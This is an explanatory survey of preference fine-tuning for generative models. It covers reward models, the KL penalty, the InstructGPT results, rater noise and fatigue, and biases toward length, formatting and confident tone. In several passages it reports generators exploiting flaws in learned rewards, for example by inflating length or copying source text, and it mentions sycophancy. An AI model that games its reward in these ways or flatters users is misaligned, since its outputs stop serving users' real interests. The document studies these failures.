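# Fine-tuning generative models on many people's preferences, and how it fails

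## How people's ratings become a training signal

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, toward outputs that people like better. Developers collect many people's judgements of the model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the generative model to produce outputs that score well on the predictions. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose modern form dates from work on simulated robots and video games in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into a model that follows instructions.

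The generator, called the policy in technical papers, is the model being trained. A rater is anyone whose judgement of outputs is used in training, whether a paid worker, a volunteer or an ordinary user who presses a button. The reward model is a second model that gives any output a score predicting how much people will prefer it.

### Why the goal is hard to write down

For an input x (the prompt), a generator assigns a probability P(y | x) to every possible output y, and a program picks one, often by drawing at random from that distribution. In text generators, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the tokens before it (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, *Bridging the Gap*). If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", and gives the full stop 0.8 after that, the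 answer "Paris." has a probability of 0.72. The other 0.28 is spread over other answers, some of them wrong. Training moves probability from some outputs to others, so somebody has to decide which outputs should become more likely.

In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model to make each next token in a huge body of human writing as probable as they can. This teaches the model to imitate the writing, which is only loosely related to producing good text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives two reasons. The training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms. It also rewards the model for putting probability on every human example, including the bad ones.

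Researchers have tried several formulas for measuring quality. For summaries, the usual one was ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. If the reference is "The firm lost money last year", the sentence "The firm lost no money last year" shares nearly every word with it but means the opposite. "The company made a loss in 2019" shares almost no words with the reference, though it may mean the same thing. Fernandes and colleagues note that such measures often don't match human judgements of quality, particularly once developers optimise a model hard to score well on them.

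The difficulty also arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but nobody knows how to write that function, and a simple approximation tends to produce behaviour that scores well without being what the person wanted. Yet the same person can quickly see which of two attempts went better. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, writes that a core intuition for why the method works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

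### Kinds of rating

The basic unit is the comparison, in which a rater picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier for people to give than numerical scores in some domains, and equally useful for learning what people preferred. Raters use numerical scales differently, so a strict rater's 3 may mean the same as a generous rater's 5. Scores also distinguish poorly between outputs of similar quality. Comparisons avoid both problems, but they are purely relative, so the preferred output may still be bad.

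Developers collect comparisons in several formats. A rater may rank several outputs at once; ranking four yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. A rater may also say how strongly they prefer one output, for instance on a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale, whose even number of steps rules out ties. According to Lambert, developers usually reduce the answer to a win or loss before they train the reward model, which discards the strength of the preference.

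Raters can also score a single answer, for example from 1 to 5. Developers can turn these scores into comparisons by pairing the top-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. Chatbot users more often see thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each click records a positive or negative rating of one answer, from a user who saw no alternative and chose to respond.

The cheapest way to collect ratings is to infer them from users' behaviour. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several images for each prompt and counts the one a user selects as preferred. Preferences can also be inferred when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, or when a searcher clicks the third result and ignores the first two. Such data are plentiful, but nobody asked these people to judge quality. The programmer, for example, may have accepted the line because it was quicker to repair than to retype.

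Raters can also write criticism or correct the text themselves. This feedback provides far more information than a click but is harder to turn into a number.

### From comparisons to scores

A pile of wins and losses is not yet a score. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It supposes that every output has a hidden score r, and that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

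P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The Bradley-Terry model uses the gap between two responses' scores to predict how often raters will prefer one to the other. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings used in chess, in which the gap between two players' points gives the odds of a win. Equal scores mean an even chance. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the estimated gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only the gaps affect predictions, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the scores of the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

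Under the formula, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the gaps add up to about 1.69, and A must beat C about 84% of the time. Real raters' choices may not fit this prediction. It is also impossible to tell from a gap of 0.85 where the 70% came from. One undecided person who picks A seven times out of ten gives the same number as a population in which 70% always pick A and 30% always pick B.

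With a few dozen outputs, one could solve for the scores directly. A generator can produce more texts than anyone could ever rate, so developers train a neural network to compute r(x, y) for any prompt x and output y. They usually take a language model, replace its last layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to make the raters' actual choices probable. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

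loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

In the 70-to-30 example, a reward model that scores A and B equally has an average loss of 0.69. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.61 when A scores 0.85 higher than B. At a gap of 3, equivalent to predicting that 95% of raters will choose A, the loss rises to 0.95 because each of the 30 votes for B adds a large loss. Minimizing the loss therefore moves the reward model's predictions toward the observed split and away from overconfidence.

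Christiano and colleagues refined the method by counting a tie as half a vote for each side, dropping pairs that a rater could not compare, and assuming a 10% chance that a rater answered at random. Under that last assumption, the higher-scoring option's predicted chance of winning never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores. This fits the fact that people press the wrong button at some constant rate, even when the answer is obvious.

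### How far the generator has moved

In the last step, the generator writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Without a constraint, the algorithm would keep raising the score no matter how much the generator changed. Developers therefore keep a copy of the generator from before preference training, called the reference model, and penalize the generator for diverging from it.

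The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For new probabilities p and reference probabilities q, it is the sum, over all outputs y, of p(y) × ln(p(y)/q(y)). If the reference model answers a prompt "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and training changes the split to 90/10, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. No change would give zero, and a complete switch to "yes" would give ln 2, about 0.69. The divergence also depends on the direction of the change, and a move from 90/10 back to 50/50 gives 0.51. Over a longer text, the divergences of successive choices add up, so ten independent shifts from 50/50 to 90/10 give 3.7 nats.

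Stiennon and colleagues subtracted this quantity from the reward, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets the price of moving:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(P_new(y | x) / P_reference(y | x)).

The subtracted term, averaged over the generator's own outputs, is β times the KL divergence. It is meant to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's predictions have some basis.

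### Three papers, 2017 to 2022

Learning from human ratings is older than these papers, but Christiano and colleagues reduced the human time it required enough to make it practical for large neural networks. Such networks needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, too much for people to score in full. In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one, typically within three to five seconds. A reward model trained on those choices scored everything else, so people judged less than 1% of what the system did. Most of the standard tasks needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a reward formula.

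Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language, using a larger model and supervising raters more closely than earlier attempts had. They gathered about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of posts on Reddit, a discussion site, and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since the preference-trained models wrote longer summaries. Correcting for length reduced the preference for their summaries over the references by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

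The third paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), moved from one task to almost any request. To make InstructGPT, the researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning against the reward model, with a further 31,000 prompts and no new ratings. Raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt.

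These headline figures show that the training achieved its aim of producing answers that raters prefer. Results on other measures were more mixed. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation fell, but Ouyang and colleagues recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

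### Preference rewards in 2026

Developers now train models on other signals as well as raters' preferences. When a program can check an answer, such as by matching a mathematical result or running tests on code, developers tend to use its score directly in training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible because the check uses almost no resources and returns the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws the generator can exploit. The guide acknowledges that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way.

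Two other signals are used for open-ended tasks. The first is a score based on a rubric, which breaks quality into explicit criteria. A language model judges the output against each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. The drawback, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), is that this method depends heavily on the quality of the judge. The second signal comes from an AI model that compares outputs in place of human raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as a remedy for the limited supply of human labels.

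Developers combine these signals within a single training run. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA trained its latest Nemotron models on checkable and preference rewards together, sending each sample to whichever scorer suited it. A C++ program, for example, earned 1 for full credit on its tests and 0 otherwise. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used rule-based checkers for logic and code, a rubric judge for research reports, and, for tasks that could not be verified, a reward model trained on preferences.

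A reward model can now be a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then scores each and ranks them, as in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). According to its earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA used such models because they cope better with unfamiliar outputs than traditional Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. NVIDIA's training data still included human comparisons, both annotators' preferences from HelpSteer3 and votes from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots. The reward model of *Step 3.5 Flash* also learned from pairs, through a loss much like the one above.

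Training called RLHF no longer necessarily involves new human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses the term for training against an off-the-shelf reward model, with no new human labels.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. It also says the later training stages aim for behaviour in line with a written constitution, so the ratings serve a standard that the company set in advance. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, and adds that the company may train on chats where users leave feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

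Preference rewards are still in use, but their weight relative to other training signals is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shapes a model's behaviour. It listed correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the considerations, but did not give their weights. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and are not very open about the process, and Lambert says the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

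### The chain from benefit to output

Between a person's interests and a generator's answer lie several steps. Suppose someone with a cough asks a chatbot whether to worry.

1. What is good for the person. The cough has lasted six weeks, and a doctor should look at it.
2. What the person would prefer on reflection. With the facts and some time to think, they would want an answer that told them so.
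3. The rating they give. Late at night, with two answers on the screen, they pick the one that calls coughs common and usually harmless.
4. The combined rating. Their choice joins thousands of others, many from people whose coughs were ordinary colds, and an aggregation rule, stated or implicit, turns them all into one ranking or score.
5. The reward model's prediction. The network estimates that combined rating for answers that nobody has rated.
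6. The generator's output. Training makes some answers more probable, possibly including answers that score well for reasons no rater ever had.

At every step, the training signal can diverge from what people want, and InstructGPT had some clear examples. Its raters had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users wanted. They prioritized helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluation Ouyang and colleagues had them prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers considered what really mattered. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

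The remedy depends on where the gap lies. If raters would reject the soothing answer about the cough but the reward model scores it highly, the prediction is wrong, and more or better comparisons should help. If raters would choose the soothing answer, the prediction is right but their preference is a poor guide. Stiennon and colleagues describe an example of the second problem in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries. Its raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, so the generator learned to copy. The raters thought the results were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. A more accurate model of those raters would presumably have led to more copying.

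## What one rating measures: noise, missing opinions and fatigue

The rating is the first step in that chain that developers can observe. A click on answer A is evidence that the rater prefers A, provided that they had a preference and the task recorded it. Survey researchers have doubted both conditions since the 1960s. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these conditions have mostly been taken for granted in preference training, and test them on two public datasets.

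### What can lie behind a rating

A rater with a stable preference would give about the same rating a week later, or if the question were worded differently. Random error is the variation around that rating. Someone who thinks an answer deserves about 70 points might give it 66 one day and 75 another, or might press the wrong button.

A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion on the question. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents probably had no opinion. Later work summarized by Ghafouri and colleagues suggests that such people answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that survey results can change substantially when "I don't know" is an option.

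A constructed preference is a judgement that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same. They also sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score, so when developers turn scores into comparisons, the results may not match the choices raters would make directly. These judgements still show some of what the rater cares about, but a different wording might have brought out other considerations.

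A measurement artefact comes from the rating task itself, such as when a rater misreads the scale, skims the answers or always picks the one on the left.

These cases look the same in a single rating. Asking the same rater again helps, but it doesn't reveal when raters interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may be consistent, and their disagreement will look like a difference in taste.

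### Asking the same rater again

Ghafouri and colleagues used software to search two existing datasets for accidental retests, pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. In the first dataset, PRISM, people from many countries chatted with language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 (completely benign) to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of a rater's score shifts. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

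Neither figure measures only rater error. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those the researchers judged one prompt to be worse than the other. According to their appendix, the 35.7% includes 106 cases in which the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as a careful rater might. The PRISM figure depends heavily on what counts as a pair. In a second count at the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent. That count seems to match prompts but not replies, so many of the gaps may just mean that people liked one reply more than another.

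The other three PluriHarms pairs give a better test, because the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be the same request in different words. Raters' two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the widest gap, one rater gave 100 to one wording of a dangerous technical request and 0 to the other. Gaps above 30 points occurred 5% of the time for a harmless question about business executives' education, but 22% and 24% of the time for the two technical requests, perhaps because few raters knew enough to judge the danger.

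PRISM also contains exact repeats, in which the same person scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted by hand the 44 repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one rater's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
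| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The greeting is a convincing example because it is hard to imagine a taste in greetings that would produce all three scores. The proportions in the table are less reliable. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the 57% they call non-attitudes doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also decided partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a very unstable constructed preference would look the same to an observer.

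A study can measure how consistent its raters are by showing them some items twice without telling them. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 of these hidden repeats. One gave the same label as before on 61 (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). The study had two annotators and asked about style, so it is only a rough guide to how consistently people rate chatbots.

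### Whether unstable raters tilt the verdict

The more consequential claim in *Position* is that inconsistent raters are also more lenient. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues instead sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in equally large random samples of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the scores vary about as much within a theme as they do in a random sample, and most raters averaged below that. The more consistent half of the raters, those with the lower ratios, gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average harm score was −0.65.

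This measure has a serious weakness, because a single theme can contain both mild and alarming prompts. A rater who tells them apart will have widely spread scores, while one who gives every prompt a 90 will look both consistent and strict. The link between spread and leniency may therefore partly reflect discernment, and retests would be needed to find out.

Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels, repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it scored above 50. They report that leaving out the inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they list 17 flips when only the more consistent half votes, which would be 11% of 150 prompts, and 11 flips when only the less consistent half votes. The 18.6% seems to combine the two counts. Some flips would probably occur whichever raters were dropped, because Li and colleagues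 deliberately chose many borderline prompts. The simulation didn't include panels drawn from a random half of the raters, which would have shown how many.

The study gives a reason to doubt that developers can solve the problem by hiring different raters. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, which varied more between themes than between raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they call the effect on trained models an open question.

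### What agreement between raters allows

Most preference datasets contain few repeat ratings by the same person, so developers usually report how often different raters agree. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%.

These rates limit how well any reward model can predict a rater's choice. Suppose a share p of raters prefers the more popular answer in a pair. Two raters picked at random then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a model that always picks the popular answer matches a random rater with probability p. If p is the same for every pair, 72.6% agreement implies that p is about 0.84. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, the best possible accuracy equals the agreement rate, 72.6%. The best possible accuracy must therefore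 lie between 73% and 84%, depending on how disagreement is spread over the pairs.

InstructGPT's reward models came close to the lower end of that range. They predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. Further training could not have raised their accuracy to 95%, though a model given each rater's identity might have done better. The ceiling applies only to individual choices, and a good model could match a large panel's majority choice more often.

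Some of a reward model's apparent mistakes may come from bad labels. In *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025), a reward model trained on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 comparisons still scored the answer raters had rejected higher in 26% of them. When GPT-4 Turbo assessed the same answers, it agreed with the human rater on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had got right both before and after this training, but on only 34% of the pairs that it had got wrong both times. Since the two models had been trained separately, Revel and colleagues infer that ambiguous entries explain some of the apparent mistakes. The two models could also share a bias that the raters lacked.

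### Tired, hurried and absent raters

Rating well takes effort. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of answers. A rater who is tired, rushed or badly paid can save effort by settling for the first rating that seems acceptable, which survey researchers call satisficing. The rater might choose whichever answer comes first, repeat the previous label, or judge by length or another feature visible at a glance.

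Direct measurements of noise and fatigue in preference ratings are hard to find. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) reports that when raters chose between two options, quality fell by 0.08 an hour, and that they repeated 73% of their choices a week later. But these numbers are weak evidence, because the study had only five raters per method and the paper doesn't define its quality measure.

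Other kinds of labelling offer better evidence of fatigue. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Runs of identical labels grew longer, especially for two of the students, as one would expect if they were paying less attention. Tweet length made almost no difference to agreement, which suggests that the later tweets weren't simply harder.

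Abdulmumin and colleagues found that the decline in agreement was linked more closely to the time between the students' labels than to how fast they worked. The students sped up from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, but the largest increase in speed came while agreement was still high. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. The later batches took weeks and coincided with university deadlines, so we can't distinguish tiredness from divided attention or slowly diverging standards in these data.

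One of the two annotators in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* also changed more between days than within a batch. This annotator labelled 5.6% of a group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, with no upward trend inside either. The other annotator's rate stayed flat after the first fifth of the items. In commercial preference data, the early batches can be the worst. Lambert expects developers to throw out a larger share of them than of later batches, because the developer and the supplier are still working out what they want.

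Accounts of raters' working conditions make satisficing plausible. *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* quotes a 2025 Guardian report on the thousands of people who rate Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. The Guardian spoke to ten current and former employees. In another extract, quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, one worker says that tightening constraints made her question the quality of her work and the reliability of the AI. A contract worker for another company, Appen, warned the US Congress in 2023 that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". These accounts don't measure how many ratings went wrong, and conditions vary. A freelance journalist told Nieman Lab that rating work, mostly at $17 to $20 an hour and in half-hour blocks, was an "incredibly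 helpful" source of income.

Some raters use AI to do their work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that multiple contractors working on OpenAI's models were fired for this. One said they "felt no joy in the work" and had needed "a little boost". Supervisors look for repetitive wording and suspiciously fast completion, and are instructed in one internal document not to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. Nobody has published a figure for how common AI use is among raters. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one, and doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating.

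### When errors cancel out

Suppose 80% of careful raters prefer answer A, but a fifth of all raters pick at random. A's share falls to 74%, and the estimated gap in scores under the Bradley–Terry model shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models carelessness this way, giving each rater a fixed probability of treating an item carefully and otherwise choosing at random. If the same fifth deliberately chose the answer they thought worse, A's share would drop to 68% and the gap to 0.75. A still ranks higher in both cases, but the reward model learns a weaker preference than people have.

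More ratings can overcome independent errors. If each rater picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority vote of five raters is right 68% of the time, of 25 raters about 85%, and of 101 raters about 98%.

Averaging does not remove errors that lean one way. Suppose each rater's score misses the true value by a random amount with a standard deviation of 20 points, and some feature of the task also pushes everyone's score up by 10. The average score then has the following typical error (root mean square).

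| Number of raters | Random errors only | Random errors plus a shared lean of 10 points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.0 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

Beyond the first few dozen raters, extra ratings barely improve the figures in the last column. They only make developers more confident in a number that is 10 points too high.

PluriHarms has a real example of each pattern. On the two technical requests, 22% and 24% of raters scored the two wordings more than 30 points apart. For one request, the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings nearly cancelled. For the other, they were 79.6 and 64.7, so either the wording pushed people in a common direction or the two versions were less equivalent than the researchers thought. Under either explanation, averaging over a hundred raters did not remove the difference.

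Non-attitudes can therefore be fairly harmless. If nobody cares which of two greetings a chatbot uses, random clicks will average out to a gap of zero, which is correct, and the developer has only wasted some money. Non-attitudes become a problem when people without an opinion all rely on the same cue. Copied answers have the same effect. Suppose 80 sincere raters prefer A by 44 to 36, while 20 others paste in the same chatbot's answer, which is B. B then wins 56 to 44 because the chatbot's answer was counted 20 times.

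Developers often collect only one rating per comparison and rely on the reward model to average across similar pairs. Random mistakes tend to average out this way, but the model can learn a mistake that recurs whenever an answer has some visible feature. Even random mistakes can make the tuned model worse. *How Humans Help LLMs* reproduces a 2024 result by Gao and colleagues that links the share of noisy preferences in the training data to the tuned model's performance.

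### Checks and remedies

The cheapest way to check a rater's consistency is to show them some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which can raise suspicion about a rater but not confirm it, because someone who clicks at random between two answers will match at least 13 of 20 earlier choices about 13% of the time. The repeats should also swap the order of the answers, or a person who always picks the left one will look perfectly consistent.

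Random ordering is useful because it turns a rater's bias toward one side into noise. In its image-preference study, *SIPO* (2025) randomly placed each model's image on the left or right in every comparison, so a habit of clicking left would not consistently favour one model. It discarded responses from people who chose the same side almost every time. It also let raters take breaks and gave each group the 200 comparisons in a different order, so that the same pairs did not always come last.

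Raters also need a way to say that they have no preference. Lambert shows an example of ChatGPT offering him two nearly identical answers, and a forced choice between such answers is close to a coin toss. But "These are equally good" and "I can't judge this" mean different things. The first is an opinion and supports a gap of zero between the answers, while the second gives no information about the gap and should probably stay out of the training data. A tired rater may overuse either option. Ghafouri and colleagues advise tracking how often people choose "unsure", since a high rate may point to unclear criteria. When raters interpret "helpful" differently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing the word with narrower questions, such as whether the answer is accurate and complete.

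Developers can also give some raters more weight, multiplying each person's contribution to the reward model's loss by a reliability score, but the score is hard to choose. Du bases it partly on how much a rater agrees with the others, which would reduce the influence of anyone with a stable but unusual opinion. A score based on self-consistency avoids that problem but may not be neutral either. If the more consistent raters in PluriHarms really are stricter, giving them extra weight also means choosing a stricter standard of harm.

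## Biases that raters share

A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction, so unlike random error it doesn't average out as ratings accumulate. Suppose two answers are equally useful, but one is twice as long because it repeats itself, and 60% of people pick the longer one. Asking more people will make the developer more confident that the longer answer is more useful, even though it isn't.

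If most people like a chatbot with a dry sense of humour, that is a shared taste rather than a bias, and a reward model that learns it has learned something true about them. But a bias can produce exactly the same votes as a taste.

### Is liking longer answers a bias?

Someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet and prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one. They may have a legitimate reason: the longer answer may include a warning about bleach, or they may enjoy a fuller explanation. But they may also have taken length as a sign of care. That is a bias by their own standard if they would change their mind on noticing that the last 200 words repeat the first 100.

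In the Manning edition of his textbook, Lambert argues for treating style as a real preference. He calls it a lasting source of human value, closely tied to the information it conveys, and says RLHF would have some value even if it only made models more fun. This argument is strongest for people who chat for pleasure. It is weaker for paid raters, who don't need the answer themselves and so never discover that the useful part was hard to find.

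Raters seem to notice padding eventually. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found that crowd workers' quality scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. It is unclear how much of that rise was a reward for extra content.

Preference training can turn a mild bias towards longer outputs into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and tuned a 7-billion-parameter generator against each. An automatic procedure labelled the third dataset, so raters can't have caused its bias towards length.

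| | WebGPT (human ratings) | Stack Exchange (upvotes) | RLCD (automatic labels) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after tuning, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more than half the time, yet the scores from a reward model trained on their choices followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the comparisons that were easy to learn. The reward model never became confident on most of the data. Where it did, it mostly favored the longer answer, and its confident mistakes were overwhelmingly cases where raters had preferred the shorter one.

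To get the last row of the table, the researchers sorted outputs into bands of similar length and compared rewards before and after tuning within each band. On WebGPT there was almost no gain within the bands. They also replaced the reward model with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, answers tuned this way beat the untuned model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% with the length reward and 63% with the real reward model.

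Those win rates come from language models used in place of human judges, and these models may also favour longer answers. But length alone can't explain the results, because on WebGPT the longest of eight untuned drafts won only 48% of the time, despite being longer than the length-trained model's answers.

The obvious fix for length bias is to drop comparisons until longer and shorter answers win equally often. This worked well on the Stack Exchange data, where the tuned model's answers were shorter than the untuned model's and still beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing the data cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed.

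### Formatting and a confident tone

Later work found similar biases towards other features that a rater can see at a glance. *From Lists to Emojis* (2025) documents strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models. It also shows that less than 1% biased data is enough to inject a significant bias, so a habit confined to a few raters may still do harm. Lambert adds prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice. Raters also tend to favour agreement, flattery and familiar wording.

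These biases matter most when they outweigh accuracy. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), asked crowd workers, experts and language models to compare answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Factual errors such as wrong dates are harder to spot than bad grammar because raters have to look up the facts.

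A confident tone seems to make factual errors even harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues gave five models hidden instructions, sometimes to sound authoritative and persuasive and sometimes to sound cautious and uncertain. Crowd workers then marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowd workers | Factual errors found by the researchers |
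|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers' ordering is the reverse of the researchers'. The differences between tones in the researchers' column could easily be chance, because the percentages imply only about 50 to 60 checked answers per tone. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. But the 22-point gap between the two groups on assertive answers is too large to be explained by a small sample.

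Assertiveness also correlated with overall scores (0.68), though good answers may simply sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models with the same rated quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that preference training increases assertiveness. The evidence is only suggestive because the models differed in many other ways.

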